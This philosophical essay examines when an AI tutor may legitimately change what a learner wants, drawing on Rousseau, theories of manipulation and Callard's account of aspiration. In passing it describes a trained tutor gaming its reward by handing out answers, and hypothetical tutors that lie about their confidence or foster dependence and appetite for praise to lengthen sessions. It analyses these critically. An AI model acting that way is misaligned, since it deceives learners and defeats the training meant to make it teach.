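# When an AI tutor is supposed to change what the learner wants

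## Teaching someone to want something new

Education changes what people want as well as what they know. A pupil who begins the year bored by poetry may end it reading poems for pleasure, and most people would call that good teaching. Advertisers also change what people want, but people tend to approve of that less. Philosophers of education have long disputed what separates a teacher's influence from manipulation, and the dispute now applies to AI tutors, computer programs that teach through conversation. An induced preference change is a change in what someone wants that another party causes, on purpose or as a side effect.

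An old example comes from *Emile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau's treatise on education, in which he imagines himself as a boy's private tutor. Owl Eyes' *Book III* is an English text of the part about the years just before adolescence. In it, the tutor and Emile are working out where the forest lies relative to the town of Montmorency when Emile asks, "What is the use of that?" The tutor has taught him to ask this about everything, so he can hardly object. He promises to drop the subject if it turns out to be useless, and they put geography aside for the day.

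The next morning the tutor suggests a walk before breakfast. They wander into the forest and lose their way, and by noon Emile is hungry and in tears. The tutor knows the town is just behind a thicket, but he pretends to be lost too and starts asking questions. These lead Emile to reason that the forest is north of the town, so the town must be south of the forest. Shadows point north at midday, so he walks the opposite way, sees Montmorency, and shouts for his lunch. "Astronomy is some use after all," he adds. Rousseau does not mind whether the boy says this or only thinks it, "provided I do not say it myself."

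On a narrow reading, the walk gave Emile no new goal. He already wanted lunch, and he learned to use shadows to find his way to it. But Rousseau wants more than that. A few pages earlier, he writes that the tutor should give the boy "a taste" for the sciences, and that the sciences themselves can wait. Suppose that a month later, well fed and safe at home, Emile goes out on a clear night to look for the Little Bear because he likes knowing where it is. Then the tutor has changed what the boy pursues for its own sake, and not only shown him a new means to something he already wanted.

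### Preferences, tastes, goals and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that a particular person rates one thing above another. For most purposes it is enough to think of a preference as a disposition to choose or favour one thing over another, and "want" is the everyday word for it. A taste is a preference that rests on how something feels and needs no further defence, like a liking for coffee without sugar. A goal is something a person acts to bring about, and many goals only serve other goals.

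Some changes of preference are changes of belief. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities. If someone convinces her that it doesn't, she may well switch brands, though she wants healthy teeth as much as before. A few theorists suspect that every apparent change in what people want is of this kind. On their view, Emile always liked, say, feeling clever, and he learned that astronomy made him feel that way.

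The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers several kinds of evidence that basic wants can change. Researchers have had success explaining behaviour by habit, imitation and parental influence on preferences. Appetites shift with blood sugar and hormones. Adults remember loving things as children that they no longer care about, and it would be odd to say that only their information has changed. This evidence isn't quite decisive, since a theorist can always posit some deeper want that stayed the same. But the dispute matters little to a teacher, because a tutor who leaves a child wanting praise when she used to want answers has affected her either way, and we still have to ask whether the tutor should have done so.

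Values go deeper than preferences. The philosopher Agnes Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, takes over an account from Samuel Scheffler that divides valuing into four components:

- a belief that the thing is good;
- an emotional sensitivity to it;
- a disposition to treat it as a source of reasons for action;
- a tendency to experience the belief, the feelings and the reasons as warranted.

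(Scheffler applied the last component to the feelings alone, and Callard extends it.) The division is useful because a person can have some of the components without the others. Valuing a thing means both caring about it and thinking it worth caring about. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but she does not value it, and her friends would be mystified if she travelled to Germany to hear some. A person can also be drawn to something, and keep going back to it, while thinking badly of it and wishing she didn't care.

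By that standard, Emile gains rather little in the forest. He is happy mostly because he will get to eat lunch. He also learns that astronomy is useful for something, which gives him a reason to use it the next time he gets lost.

### Ways of moving a want

The bluntest way for a teacher to supply the rest is coercion, which removes the choice by force or threat. An adult is right to coerce a child by grabbing her when she reaches for something dangerous, but the child may still want the thing as much as before.

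Argument is at the other end, with the teacher giving reasons and the learner judging them. Rousseau illustrates its limits with a story about trying to give a child a taste for chemistry. He explained how ink is made, and the child asked, as usual, what use that was. So Rousseau fetched two wines and used an alkaline solution to show that the cheap one contained lead. His point was that anyone who understood how ink is made could detect poisoned wine. The child was unmoved, because he had tasted both wines and liked them, and "unwholesome" meant nothing to him. The argument was sound, but it appealed to a concern he did not have, which is the persistent difficulty with arguing someone into a new goal.

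Example and practice can work when the learner has no existing desire that an argument could appeal to. In the Owl Eyes text, the first book Emile reads is *Robinson Crusoe*, and Rousseau wants him to imagine himself as Crusoe, down to the goatskins and the umbrella. A boy who wants to build a storehouse on his island will be eager to learn everything the job requires. Rousseau openly says that the teacher has aroused this infatuation "for the purpose of using it." Practice relies on the activity itself. Callard describes her years of Greek and Latin as work at coming to like the subject, an effort by the learner that she calls aspiration.

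An incentive attaches a reward or penalty to an option, such as a prize for a finished worksheet. It may or may not change what the learner likes. A nudge changes the setting to make one option easier to choose while leaving the others open. The standard example, from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*, is a savings scheme that enrols people automatically and lets them opt out.

Deception works by giving someone a false belief. In *Benign Manipulation in Education* (2022), the philosopher of education Magen Inon describes a teacher who expects a pupil to do badly in an exam but tells him he'll do very well, because the truth would make him stop studying. She could also deceive him without saying anything false, by mentioning the one good grade he ever got and letting him draw the wrong conclusion.

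Real cases usually combine methods. Inon finds at least three in the walk near Montmorency: the tutor sets up the surroundings, lies about being lost, and guides the boy's thoughts with questions. Another scene in *Emile* goes further by adding public shame to the deception. A conjuror at a fair humiliates the boy in front of a crowd for showing off a magnet trick, and a footnote reveals that the tutor had arranged the scene and taught the conjuror his part. Yet elsewhere in the book, Rousseau says that the child should do nothing against his will.

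Inon calls such things benign manipulation, by which he means intentional influence that is neither coercion nor ideal reasoning, and that the educator has good reason to think will benefit the learner. He uses the word neutrally, so applying it to the walk does not yet condemn it. Another of his cases is hard to condemn. Some parents used to drive the long way home from the grandparents' house, a mile away, so that their son would fall asleep in the car. When he was two and a half, he asked why the drive there was so quick and the drive back took so long. Philosophers disagree about whether influence is manipulative because it tricks people, pressures them or bypasses their reason, and the word covers a good deal of ordinary family life.

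### What an AI tutor is

*Intelligent Tutoring Goes To School in the Big City* (Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) describes PAT, an algebra tutor for ninth-graders in Pittsburgh. Its core was a set of if-then rules that could generate the steps pupils take to solve a problem, including typical wrong ones. PAT compared whatever a pupil typed with these steps. If the entry matched a known mistake, such as confusing the x and y coordinates, a message explained the mistake. Otherwise, PAT mostly flagged errors without comment.

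Pupils could request hints, which came in stages. In one exercise, they work out how far they can drive a rental truck on a budget of 1,000 dollars if it costs 585 dollars plus 13 cents a mile. The first hint is that the cost depends on the distance, the second gives the formula to rearrange, and later ones are more detailed. A statistical estimate of which rules the pupil had mastered guided the choice of the next problem.

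In the 1993–94 school year, 470 pupils who used PAT together with a new curriculum outscored comparison classes by 15 percent on standardized tests and by 100 percent on tests of what the curriculum was meant to teach. Koedinger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the curriculum's, and pupils spent only about 25 of their 180 class periods on PAT. More relevant to what learners want, PAT's designers also considered motivation. Teachers wrote problems about topics such as shovelling snow for money, errors stayed private, and the researchers likened the appeal of instant feedback to that of video games. But people had written all of this down, rule by rule, so others could read it and object.

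That labour was also the weakness of the approach. *SocraticRepair* (2026), a paper on tutoring in computer programming, notes that such systems needed so much knowledge of one subject that they were hard to move to another. Large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to write a reply to almost anything, removed that obstacle. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can now make a fluent tutor with a single prompt, or set of written instructions, and that systems like Khanmigo, from the education organisation Khan Academy, already reach millions of students. But the paper also notes that a model trained to be correct will usually give the pupil the full answer, where a good tutor would often hold it back and ask a question.

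Developers can try to correct this with further training. In reinforcement learning, the model holds a tutoring conversation, often with a second model playing the pupil. A scoring procedure gives the outcome a number, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make replies like those that led to high rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats. A related method, preference optimization, uses pairs of replies with one marked as better, and trains the model to favour the better one.

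What the tutor learns then depends on what the reward measures. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a paper on training tutors this way, describes an earlier system, TutorRL, that tested its simulated pupil on the same problem the tutor had just discussed, with the tutor's words still in view. The tutor could therefore raise its reward most easily by telling the pupil the answer. To discourage this, TutorRL needed a penalty for giving answers away, with another language model as the judge, and the quality of the teaching came to depend on the balance between reward and penalty.

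Other rewards have problems too. Adak and colleagues describe a trade-off between scoring each reply and measuring later results. Scores for single replies are easy to train on but also easy to game. Later results are closer to real learning, but they are noisy, and it is hard to tell which replies produced them. Another option is learner feedback, which is plentiful and easy to collect. It consists of signals from the people who use the tutor, such as a thumbs up, a rating, the minutes they spend or whether they return the next day. A developer can turn any of these signals into a reward or use it to decide which version of the tutor to keep.

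### Ana

Ana is fourteen and imaginary. She has algebra homework, and all she wants from it is the answers.

*One Click Away* reports a two-year randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, in which pupils in daily remedial maths sessions used Khan Academy with Khanmigo set to coach them and not to give answers. In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, the education journalist Jill Barshay (2026) reports that access to the tutor did not improve maths performance more than practice on Khan Academy alone.

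A tutor could lock the answers until Ana has made an attempt. She would then do more algebra, but if she went straight back to copying once they were unlocked, the tutor would have changed her behaviour but not what she wants. A change in her wants would show in what she does when the answers are freely available and no exam is near.

If it does show up, Ana may have come to like working problems out. The tutor has kept giving her problems slightly harder than the ones she could do last week and has let her finish them herself. One evening she covers the solution with her hand because she wants to solve the problem before seeing the answer. If she also thinks this is a good thing to care about, she has all four of Scheffler's components.

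A learner might instead come to like easy praise. Her tutor has called every line she types brilliant, and she now picks the simplest exercises because they bring the most praise. She might be embarrassed to admit that this is why she picks them.

The learner may instead come to want the tutor's company. It asks about her friends by name and says it missed her, and she opens it in the evening even when she has no homework. She may see nothing wrong with that, and she may still do a fair amount of algebra.

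Each of these is a change in what Ana wants, and after any of them she might well give the tutor a thumbs up and come back the next day. Most parents would be pleased by the first and uneasy about the other two. But Ana didn't ask for any of them. The tutor that best fit what she wanted at the start was the one that gave her the answers and let her close the laptop.

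## The view that good influence works through the learner's reasons

One answer is that Ana need not have asked for the change. On this view, a change in what she wants is legitimate if she comes to it by seeing reasons for it, and manipulative if the tutor bypasses her reasoning. The Ana who covers the solution with her hand has learned that she remembers a method for weeks when she works it out herself, and that she enjoys the moment when it works. Both are reasons to want to work out more methods herself. When Ana picks easy exercises instead, the only reason she has found to prefer them is the tutor's effusive praise.

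On this view, teachers can do more than argue. Rousseau's failure with the poisoned wine shows why argument alone would be hopeless. A teacher can also put a learner where she can see a reason for herself, by setting her a problem or taking her to a concert. The view excludes changes that would have happened even if there had been no good reason for them.

The appeal of this view is partly moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who writes that a manipulator takes an interest in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers." Influencing a learner that way treats her as a device. Working through her reasons also has the practical advantage that she can reconsider what she wants if a reason turns out to be false. If Ana takes up algebra because she thinks vets need it, and then finds out that they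 don't, she can drop it. She couldn't correct a want this way if it hadn't come from a reason. The tutor also doesn't have to know what is best for her, so long as it is honest about the case for each option.

Inon explains why teachers often fall short of this ideal. A pupil may be unable to follow the reasons, explaining takes effort from both teacher and pupil, and someone who accepts that smoking is bad for her may keep smoking. Falling short is harder to justify for software that can explain things to one pupil at any hour than for a teacher with thirty pupils.

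### "I am sure you can do this"

This view depends on what it means to get around someone's reasoning, and philosophers disagree about that. Inon gives a useful test case from his first teaching job. He would encourage a student by saying "I am sure you can do this" when he wasn't sure at all, and after one of his first days he reflected that he had never told so many lies in a day.

Suppose that Ana's tutor does the same. It keeps a running estimate of her skills, as PAT did, and the estimate gives her a one in five chance of solving the next problem without help. The tutor tells her that it is sure she can do it, because pupils who read that line keep working for longer. Ana was about to give up, and now she tries. (Whether a language model believes anything is a hard question. Here "without believing it" means only that the sentence and the estimate disagree.)

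Many philosophers tie manipulation to deception, and they would readily call this case manipulation, because Ana works harder in the mistaken belief that the tutor has confidence in her. Trickery accounts extend the idea beyond false beliefs. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. For example, beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. So a message that filled Ana with groundless excitement could count as manipulation even if every word were accurate.

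Defenders of trickery accounts disagree about whether the fault must be real or only a fault in the manipulator's view. If Ana solves the problem, she was right to think she could, so defenders who require a real fault can object only to the tutor's pretended certainty. Those who go by the manipulator's view can also object to the tutor leading her to think she could solve it, because the tutor thought she would probably fail.

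Accounts of manipulation as deception or trickery don't cover cases that happen in the open, where nobody has a false belief. Inon takes an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which two colleagues, Wilson and Adams, are up for the same promotion. Adams is a recovering alcoholic. Wilson drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and is open about why. Eventually she relapses and he gets the job. In Inon's classroom version, a teacher who earns a bonus for good results announces that she will post the exam rankings where parents can see them, praise the pupils at the top and shame those at the bottom. She explains her motives to the class.

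The exam rankings work by pressure, and some accounts of manipulation begin with pressure too. On these accounts, a manipulator makes refusing unpleasant, but not unpleasant enough to amount to force. In an early example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. By this standard the tutor's line barely counts as manipulation, because Ana can shrug it off. But it would count if she had come to want the tutor's company and good opinion, as one version of her did, because the same seven words could then put quite strong pressure on her.

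Few writers think that all manipulation is pressure, since a smooth lie can manipulate people without pressuring them. Noggle has more recently tried to unify trickery and pressure by saying that all manipulation induces a mistake. On his view, trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure makes people act against their own better judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it remains to be seen whether pressure works that way.

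### When reasoning stays intact

Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses or subverts the target's reasoning, a definition close to the view under discussion. Subliminal advertising would bypass reasoning if it worked as people imagine, but Ana reasons from what the tutor tells her. She thinks, "The tutor has seen all my work and it is sure, so this is worth another ten minutes." Only the premise of that inference is bad. We could say that giving someone a bad premise subverts her reasoning, but then the account adds little to the charge of deception.

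But perhaps the line works by changing her mood, and any friendly sentence would have had the same effect. That would be non-rational influence. Showing someone a graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs is also non-rational influence, as is asking a child to imagine how it would feel if someone did that to her, yet few people would call either one manipulation.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, challenges the definition by arguing that someone can manipulate you without impairing your reasoning. He begins with milder cases. In one, a doctor wants a ninety-year-old patient to decline a scarce treatment, so he tells her that 10 percent of patients don't survive it rather than that 90 percent do. The doctor doesn't lie or make her panic, but he exploits a known flaw in how people handle numbers.

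Gorin's main case involves no flawed reasoning. James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies, and he knows Jacques thinks life would not be worth living if God did not exist. So James gives him the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques considers them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. One can reply that Jacques should never have tied the value of his life to God's existence, and so was not responding well to his reasons. That may be true, but the fault seems to lie in Jacques's starting belief, not in anything James did to his reasoning.

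If Gorin is right, an influence can work through a learner's reasons and still be manipulative. For example, a tutor might give Ana only true and sensible reasons for doing more algebra, but select them because they lengthen her sessions. If false reasons started to lengthen her sessions more, the tutor would switch to those.

Gorin deals with this by suggesting that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The manipulator says whatever will work, regardless of what the person has reason to think or do. The tutor's line fails to track reasons whether or not Ana solves the problem, because it would have appeared even if her chance had been one in fifty. A message telling her that she solved three of the last four problems like this one after drawing a diagram, and suggesting that she draw one now, does track them, because it changes when her record changes. This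 account seems to be the most useful one for AI tutors, because a developer can test a tutor against it by altering a student's record and seeing what the tutor says.

Inon finds the account illuminating but thinks the case of Wilson and Adams is a counterexample. Adams knows what Wilson is doing and that she drinks because of a compulsion, so in his view she has not lost track of any reasons. This objection seems to fail, because Gorin's question is whether the influence responds to reasons, and Wilson would have waved the bottle at Adams however bad drinking was for her. Inon's example of an actor who moves an audience to tears is better. Nobody in the theatre could say quite why the performance worked, but it would be odd to accuse the actor of manipulation.

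It also matters which reasons count, because an influence might track what is good for Ana and ignore what she cares about, or the other way round. The tutor's line does serve one good reason, which is that she will learn more if she keeps trying. Gorin calls this sort of influence paternalistic manipulation. The manipulator gets a person to do something she has good reason to do, but by means that don't show her the reason.

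Another difficulty is that Gorin's manipulators do this deliberately, while Ana's tutor may not intend anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different messages and keeps those that raise engagement. Such an algorithm could easily end up using tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation doesn't require intent, and others that software can manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation as a kind of carelessness, namely influencing people without regard to whether the method reveals reasons to them. We can then ask whether anything in the tutor's design checks its encouragement against the facts, without having to settle what the tutor intends.

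### Hidden influence

The best-known account of manipulation by technology, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), emphasizes concealment. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how she decides, and online manipulation as doing this with information technology. On this account, deception is only one form of manipulation, because a manipulator can also work on desires, emotions and mental shortcuts without lying.

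Ana can read the tutor's message, but she cannot see the low estimate or the log of her past sessions, which may show that she gives up after two failures and responds to encouragement late in the evening. Susser and colleagues are right to stress this kind of knowledge. They cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook had claimed it could detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them. A tutor that talks with a child every day could learn as much incidentally.

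Guilt trips and nagging are a problem for this account, as for deception accounts, because the victim usually notices them. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried and failed to hide the strategy, but that is hard to believe of a teenager who nags her parents for a phone.

Susser and colleagues also hold that good intentions don't remove the harm of manipulation. If a bad habit you had struggled with all your life disappeared overnight, you would be glad, but you might also be suspicious, because you would no longer understand your own behaviour. Manipulation does something similar, even when it moves people towards goals they chose themselves. Susser and colleagues do not conclude that manipulation is always wrong, since saving a life could outweigh the harm. In a reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) object that only empirical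 testing could show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. That seems right about lasting effects, but it is less clear that we need an experiment to know that Ana is wrong about why she is still working this evening.

Inon thinks that no single definition covers every case of manipulation. He compares manipulation to games, which resemble one another in various ways without all sharing any one feature. For practical purposes, he counts an influence as manipulation if it deceives, pressures, subverts reasoning or fails to track reasons, and by that standard the tutor manipulates Ana. That alone does not make the tutor's conduct wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up careers for her and makes her better at examining her own choices. Many people would approve but still think an honest method would have been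 better. Ana's tutor could have used an honest method by mentioning the diagram.

### Indoctrination

A tutor could avoid manipulation by all these standards and still leave Ana unable to change her mind. Philosophers of education call this indoctrination. One of them, R. S. Peters, described it as passing on fixed beliefs in a way that discourages questions about them. Later philosophers, whose work Inon surveys, usually identify it by a closed mind, meaning that the person can't or won't give due weight to reasons for revising her beliefs.

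Manipulation is a way of influencing someone, whereas indoctrination is a kind of teaching that people usually identify by the closed mind it aims at or produces. Telling Ana "I am sure you can do this" manipulates her but doesn't close her mind, since she will find out in ten minutes whether it was true. A tutor could also spend six years giving her sound reasons to love mathematics and changing the subject whenever she wonders if music might suit her better, without ever lying to her or pressing her. Inon accepts that someone can indoctrinate with true statements and good reasons, and this looks like an example.

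Some writers use "indoctrination" only for beliefs and "conditioning" for feelings and actions. Wants don't fit neatly into either category, but the worry is the same, because either process can leave a person with attitudes that no longer respond to reasons. The view should therefore require both that Ana come to her new want by seeing reasons for it and that she still be able to give it up if better reasons turn up later.

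### Changes a person can steer

The ability to turn back is central to an account from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Nora Ammann's *Premise one* (2023), the first in a series of essays on AI and value change, argues that human values are malleable. Later essays distinguish legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedure by which a government comes to power, and a legitimate government can still govern badly. Likewise, a change of values can come about in an acceptable way whether or not the new values are good.

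In each of Ammann's examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel fell asleep at a concert, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it too. Most people will think something has gone wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's, and the outcome can't explain the difference because it is the same in both. Ammann's criterion is how far the person determined the process herself, and whether she could still slow, stop or redirect it.

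The case of Finley matters most for tutors. A recommender system, the software that picks what a video site shows next, keeps serving Finley jazz videos, and within weeks Finley is obsessed with jazz. Nobody forced Finley, but Finley wasn't following up any earlier inkling of interest, the company wanted money, and such platforms can make people watch compulsively. Ammann considers the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

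This criterion requires less insight from the learner than the view about reasons does, but more control. Daniel had only a hunch about jazz when he started, with no good argument for it, but he could have stopped at any time. Ana can stop too, by closing the laptop. But the tutor chooses the problems and decides when to praise her, and her tastes may have shifted before she notices, so her case is closer to Finley's than to Daniel's. The tutor could help by telling her what it is trying to get her to like.

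Ammann presents the criterion as a starting point and hopes to test it against parenting and education. A reader of the series has objected that some worthwhile changes may require a stretch with no way back, like a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann takes the objection seriously but would rather miss some good changes than give up the requirement. Compulsory schooling often puts children through such stretches without their choosing it.

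### The paradox of educating for autonomy

Small children are the main problem for the whole view. Parents teach a two-year-old to share and not to hit long before she can weigh the reasons. Peters drew on psychologists such as Jean Piaget, who found that explaining the reasons for rules has little effect on children below a certain age. Such children see rules as external and fixed. Yet the aim is for them to become people who do weigh reasons, and Peters wrote that they must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition."

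If only influence through reasons is legitimate, then the upbringing that makes people able to reason is illegitimate. Abdullayeva (2020), in *Educating for Autonomy*, compares such an upbringing to treating a disease with a poison that makes it worse. The thesis divides autonomy into competence, which is the ability to deliberate, and authenticity, which requires that a person's beliefs and desires be her own. Habit threatens a child's competence because it bypasses reasoning, and tradition threatens her authenticity because adults supply what she learns.

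Peters's solution is that habits can be intelligent. Someone can take off her shoes at the door automatically and still see that it keeps the floor clean, and adapt the rule when circumstances change. The same can be true of moral habits. This deals reasonably well with competence, but Abdullayeva objects that it does nothing for authenticity. A woman with a religious upbringing, in Abdullayeva's example, can question her convictions, defend them and apply them to new situations, but she may still hold them only because her parents did.

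The philosopher Harvey Siegel suggests teaching children one more habit, that of examining their other habits. Abdullayeva answers with the case of John Stuart Mill, whose father and Jeremy Bentham drilled him in rational analysis from an early age. Mill came to feel that the habit was alien to him, and he fell into a depression. But by Abdullayeva's own account, he later recommitted himself to utilitarianism, the moral theory he had grown up with, on a basis he had found in his own experience. The training that had felt alien may well have helped him do it. So Siegel's reply is better than Abdullayeva allows, although it can't guarantee that every child drilled in self-criticism will end up as Mill did.

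Noggle thinks the paradox sets too strict a standard for authenticity. If an authentic want could grow only out of an earlier authentic want, a child's first wants could not be authentic, and nobody could ever have an authentic want. He therefore treats the first self a child develops as authentic, whatever it contains. This has an ugly consequence in his own example of Olivia, whose parents raise her to believe that women should be subservient, because her desire to be subservient counts as authentic. Abdullayeva points out that if Olivia is psychologically unable to resist this desire, it is strange to call the life she builds on it autonomous.

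A better idea, proposed in the thesis, is that first wants are neither authentic nor inauthentic until the person can take a stance on them. This removes much of the paradox. A parent who teaches a toddler to share has not overridden the toddler's judgment about sharing, because the toddler did not yet have one.

A last group of replies judges an upbringing by the capacities it builds. For the philosopher Stefaan Cuypers, the important capacity is moral responsibility. By this standard, an upbringing fails if it makes a boy do the perfectly moral thing every time without ever asking if anything else matters, because he would be more like a machine than a responsible person. Abdullayeva objects that an autonomous adult might care more about art or money than about morality, and proposes judging upbringing by the child's right to an open future.

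Whichever capacity we choose, this is the best answer to the paradox, but it changes the view. We now judge the upbringing as a whole by whether it leaves the learner able to weigh reasons and revise what she wants, rather than judging each influence by whether it went through her reasons. That could excuse a lot, including the tutor's lie, if Ana ends up a better reasoner. A defender of the view can reply that an influence may bypass the learner's reasons only where she can't yet weigh them herself. This exception wouldn't cover the lie to Ana, who at fourteen can understand that she has about a one in five chance and what would improve it.

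*The ethical acceptability of personalization via intelligent systems in education* (Richter, 2025) applies the paradox to classroom technology. Much of the research on "smart classrooms" concerns cameras and sensors that monitor pupils' attention so that the system or the teacher can correct it. Richter traces this to behaviourism, the theory that learning is conditioning by rewards and other stimuli. He argues that designers who work this way never face the paradox, because they aren't trying to make anyone autonomous. He prefers systems that help pupils set goals, follow their own progress and challenge their own judgments.

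But Richter also reports a criticism from humanist educators that applies even to some of these systems. A pupil may become very skilful at organising herself to meet goals that somebody else has set. A tutor could let Ana plan her own week and answer all her questions honestly, and she might still never be prompted to ask whether she wants to learn algebra.

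## The view that the learner must be the one who changes

Another answer is that Ana must do the changing herself. A pupil who is good at meeting other people's goals may have a sound reason for everything she does, but on this view the goals become hers only if she works to care about them herself. A teacher can help with that work but can't do it for her. The fullest defence of this view is Agnes Callard's account of aspiration.

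When someone changes, Callard asks whether they have come to value something new and whether they brought the change about. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Callard counts a change as someone's own work if they changed because they thought they had a reason to. A man who gives up meat because he thinks eating it is wrong has changed himself, whereas the change has happened to him if he gives it up because the shops have run out.

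Callard herself went the other way. She was a vegetarian when she visited her extended family in Hungary, who always cooked with meat. She came to think that a good guest wouldn't keep refusing the food and would even enjoy it, so she set about learning to like meat. She calls this self-cultivation. A self-cultivator changes to serve something she already values, in this case hospitality, and can see in advance what she will gain. Ana would be cultivating herself if she already wanted to be a vet and tried to like algebra for that reason.

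Callard's move into classics was different. As a college senior, she could have said only that she hoped for "a fulfilling life." She later composed Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome and speak Latin there. She did this work to find out why the texts were worth caring about, and to come to care about them.

Many philosophers, Callard thinks, leave no room for this. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

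1. A person changes herself only if she changes for what she takes to be a reason.
2. Her reasons come from what she already values.
3. So if she has a reason to take on a new value, it must serve a value she already has, and she is cultivating herself.
4. If it serves nothing she already values, she has no reason to take it on, and the change merely happens to her.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit came to a similar conclusion about decisions such as having a child or emigrating. She argued that people care about different things before and after such a decision, so any verdict arbitrarily favours one set of concerns. L. A. Paul suggested that someone might make the choice because they want new preferences. Callard objects that this would be as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child, and that it wouldn't explain why she took up Greek rather than, say, the oboe.

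Callard herself denies the second step. She thinks students take on new values for reasons all the time, and that philosophers have overlooked the kind of reason involved.

### The music student

Callard's main example, from her book *Aspiration* (2018), involves two students, whom Katsafanas (2019) calls Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Brad is taking a music class for the grade and would be happy to get it without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would turn down any shortcut that left her no closer to appreciating music. She can't say to her own satisfaction what she expects to get out of the class. She doesn't love music yet, and sometimes has to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

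If Jane says she is listening to tonight's symphony because music is valuable in itself, she is claiming a love she doesn't have, but if she says she wants a good grade, she sounds like Brad. Callard argues that she can't just give both answers, because that would describe someone who already loves music and is, oddly, taking a music appreciation class. Callard proposes instead that Jane has a single reason with two faces. The near face is what appeals to her now, such as the grade. The distant face reflects the person she is trying to be, who listens because of what music is worth. Callard calls this a proleptic, or anticipatory, reason.

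Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, contrasts the idea with internalism, the theory that a person has reason to do only what she could arrive at by reasoning properly from her present desires. Callard argues that Jane can't get to the distant face that way, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values she already has.

### Whether Jane needs a new kind of reason

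Katsafanas isn't convinced, and cites his own experience with running. He once detested it, though he liked being outside and having a chance to clear his mind, and he kept at it because he wanted to enjoy it. As running got easier, he noticed new things to like about it, such as a sense of control over his fatigue, and eventually he loved it for itself. His reasons changed as he did, but at each stage he had enough ordinary reasons to go on.

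He also denies that reasons that don't simply add up are special. A skilled athlete wants both to win and to face opponents who might beat him. Neither desire alone describes him, but nobody concludes that he has a two-faced reason. As for Jane's vagueness, most people understand only part of what they are doing. She can say that music seems to be worth something, or that people she respects love it, and that is enough to make sense of her taking the class.

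In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson (2024) makes the harsher complaint that Callard's student never seems to want to listen to music. She feels guilty about not appreciating it and bribes herself to sit through it, and Wolfson suspects that stamp collecting would have done just as well. He offers two other descriptions of her. In one, she has heard something that baffled and intrigued her, and she takes the class to find out what she was missing. In the other, she is dissatisfied with herself for failing to like something she thinks she ought to like. In both cases, she already has ordinary reasons to take the class. Wolfson thinks Callard is wrong to treat someone who partly grasps a value as if she didn't grasp it at all yet and would only later grasp it fully.

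These objections seem right about proleptic reasons. If something in music already interests Jane, she doesn't need to borrow a reason from her future self. (Wolfson is less fair to Callard's aspirants in general. Callard remembers walking through Berkeley thinking about a vanished world and feeling grateful to the scribes who had copied its books.) But a teacher can do without proleptic reasons, because the view needs only the difference between Jane and Brad, which neither critic denies.

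Wolfson's stronger objection is that the impetus for a new interest comes from outside. Nobody can make herself be struck by a piece of music. Callard concedes something like this in her book, saying that aspiration starts before the aspirant has control over it. The demand that the learner do the changing therefore can't apply to the very beginning, when somebody or something else has to give her a first glimpse of the new interest. A small child likewise can't choose the habits that will later let her reason.

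### What the view asks of a teacher

Callard compares three pictures of a student. The consumer already knows what she wants, and a tutor that hands Ana her answers treats her as a consumer. In the parental picture, adults know what the education is for and keep the child at it through authority, compulsion, enjoyment and rewards. Callard accepts this for young children but finds it disrespectful by the time they reach college. The third is the aspirant, who needs help but is still in charge. The best teacher Callard ever had would stare at her while she spoke and then say, "Another sentence." Callard would panic, then find that she had another one.

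In *The Transformative Classroom*, Douglas Yacek rejects three models of how education should transform people and builds his own theory of teaching on Callard's idea. Dahlbeck (2022) summarizes the three models clearly in *Transformative gestures*. Teachers who aim at conversion unsettle their students' view of society so that they will take up a political ideal. These teachers invite open dialogue, but usually not about the ideal itself. Teachers who aim at emancipation want students to shed values that came from other people and find their authentic selves. Teachers who aim at reconstruction disrupt students' habits of thought so that students will rebuild them better, but the danger is that the disruption never stops.

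Yacek objects that this disruption can take a lot away from a student without giving her anything to care about. She may become estranged from her family and community, or learn to value change for its own sake. In *Aspirational Standing*, Fantuzzo (2022) illustrates the contrast with two teachers. One tells a student that she has problems and that he must change her before she will be fit to befriend a certain person. The other tells her that person is wonderful and offers to introduce them.

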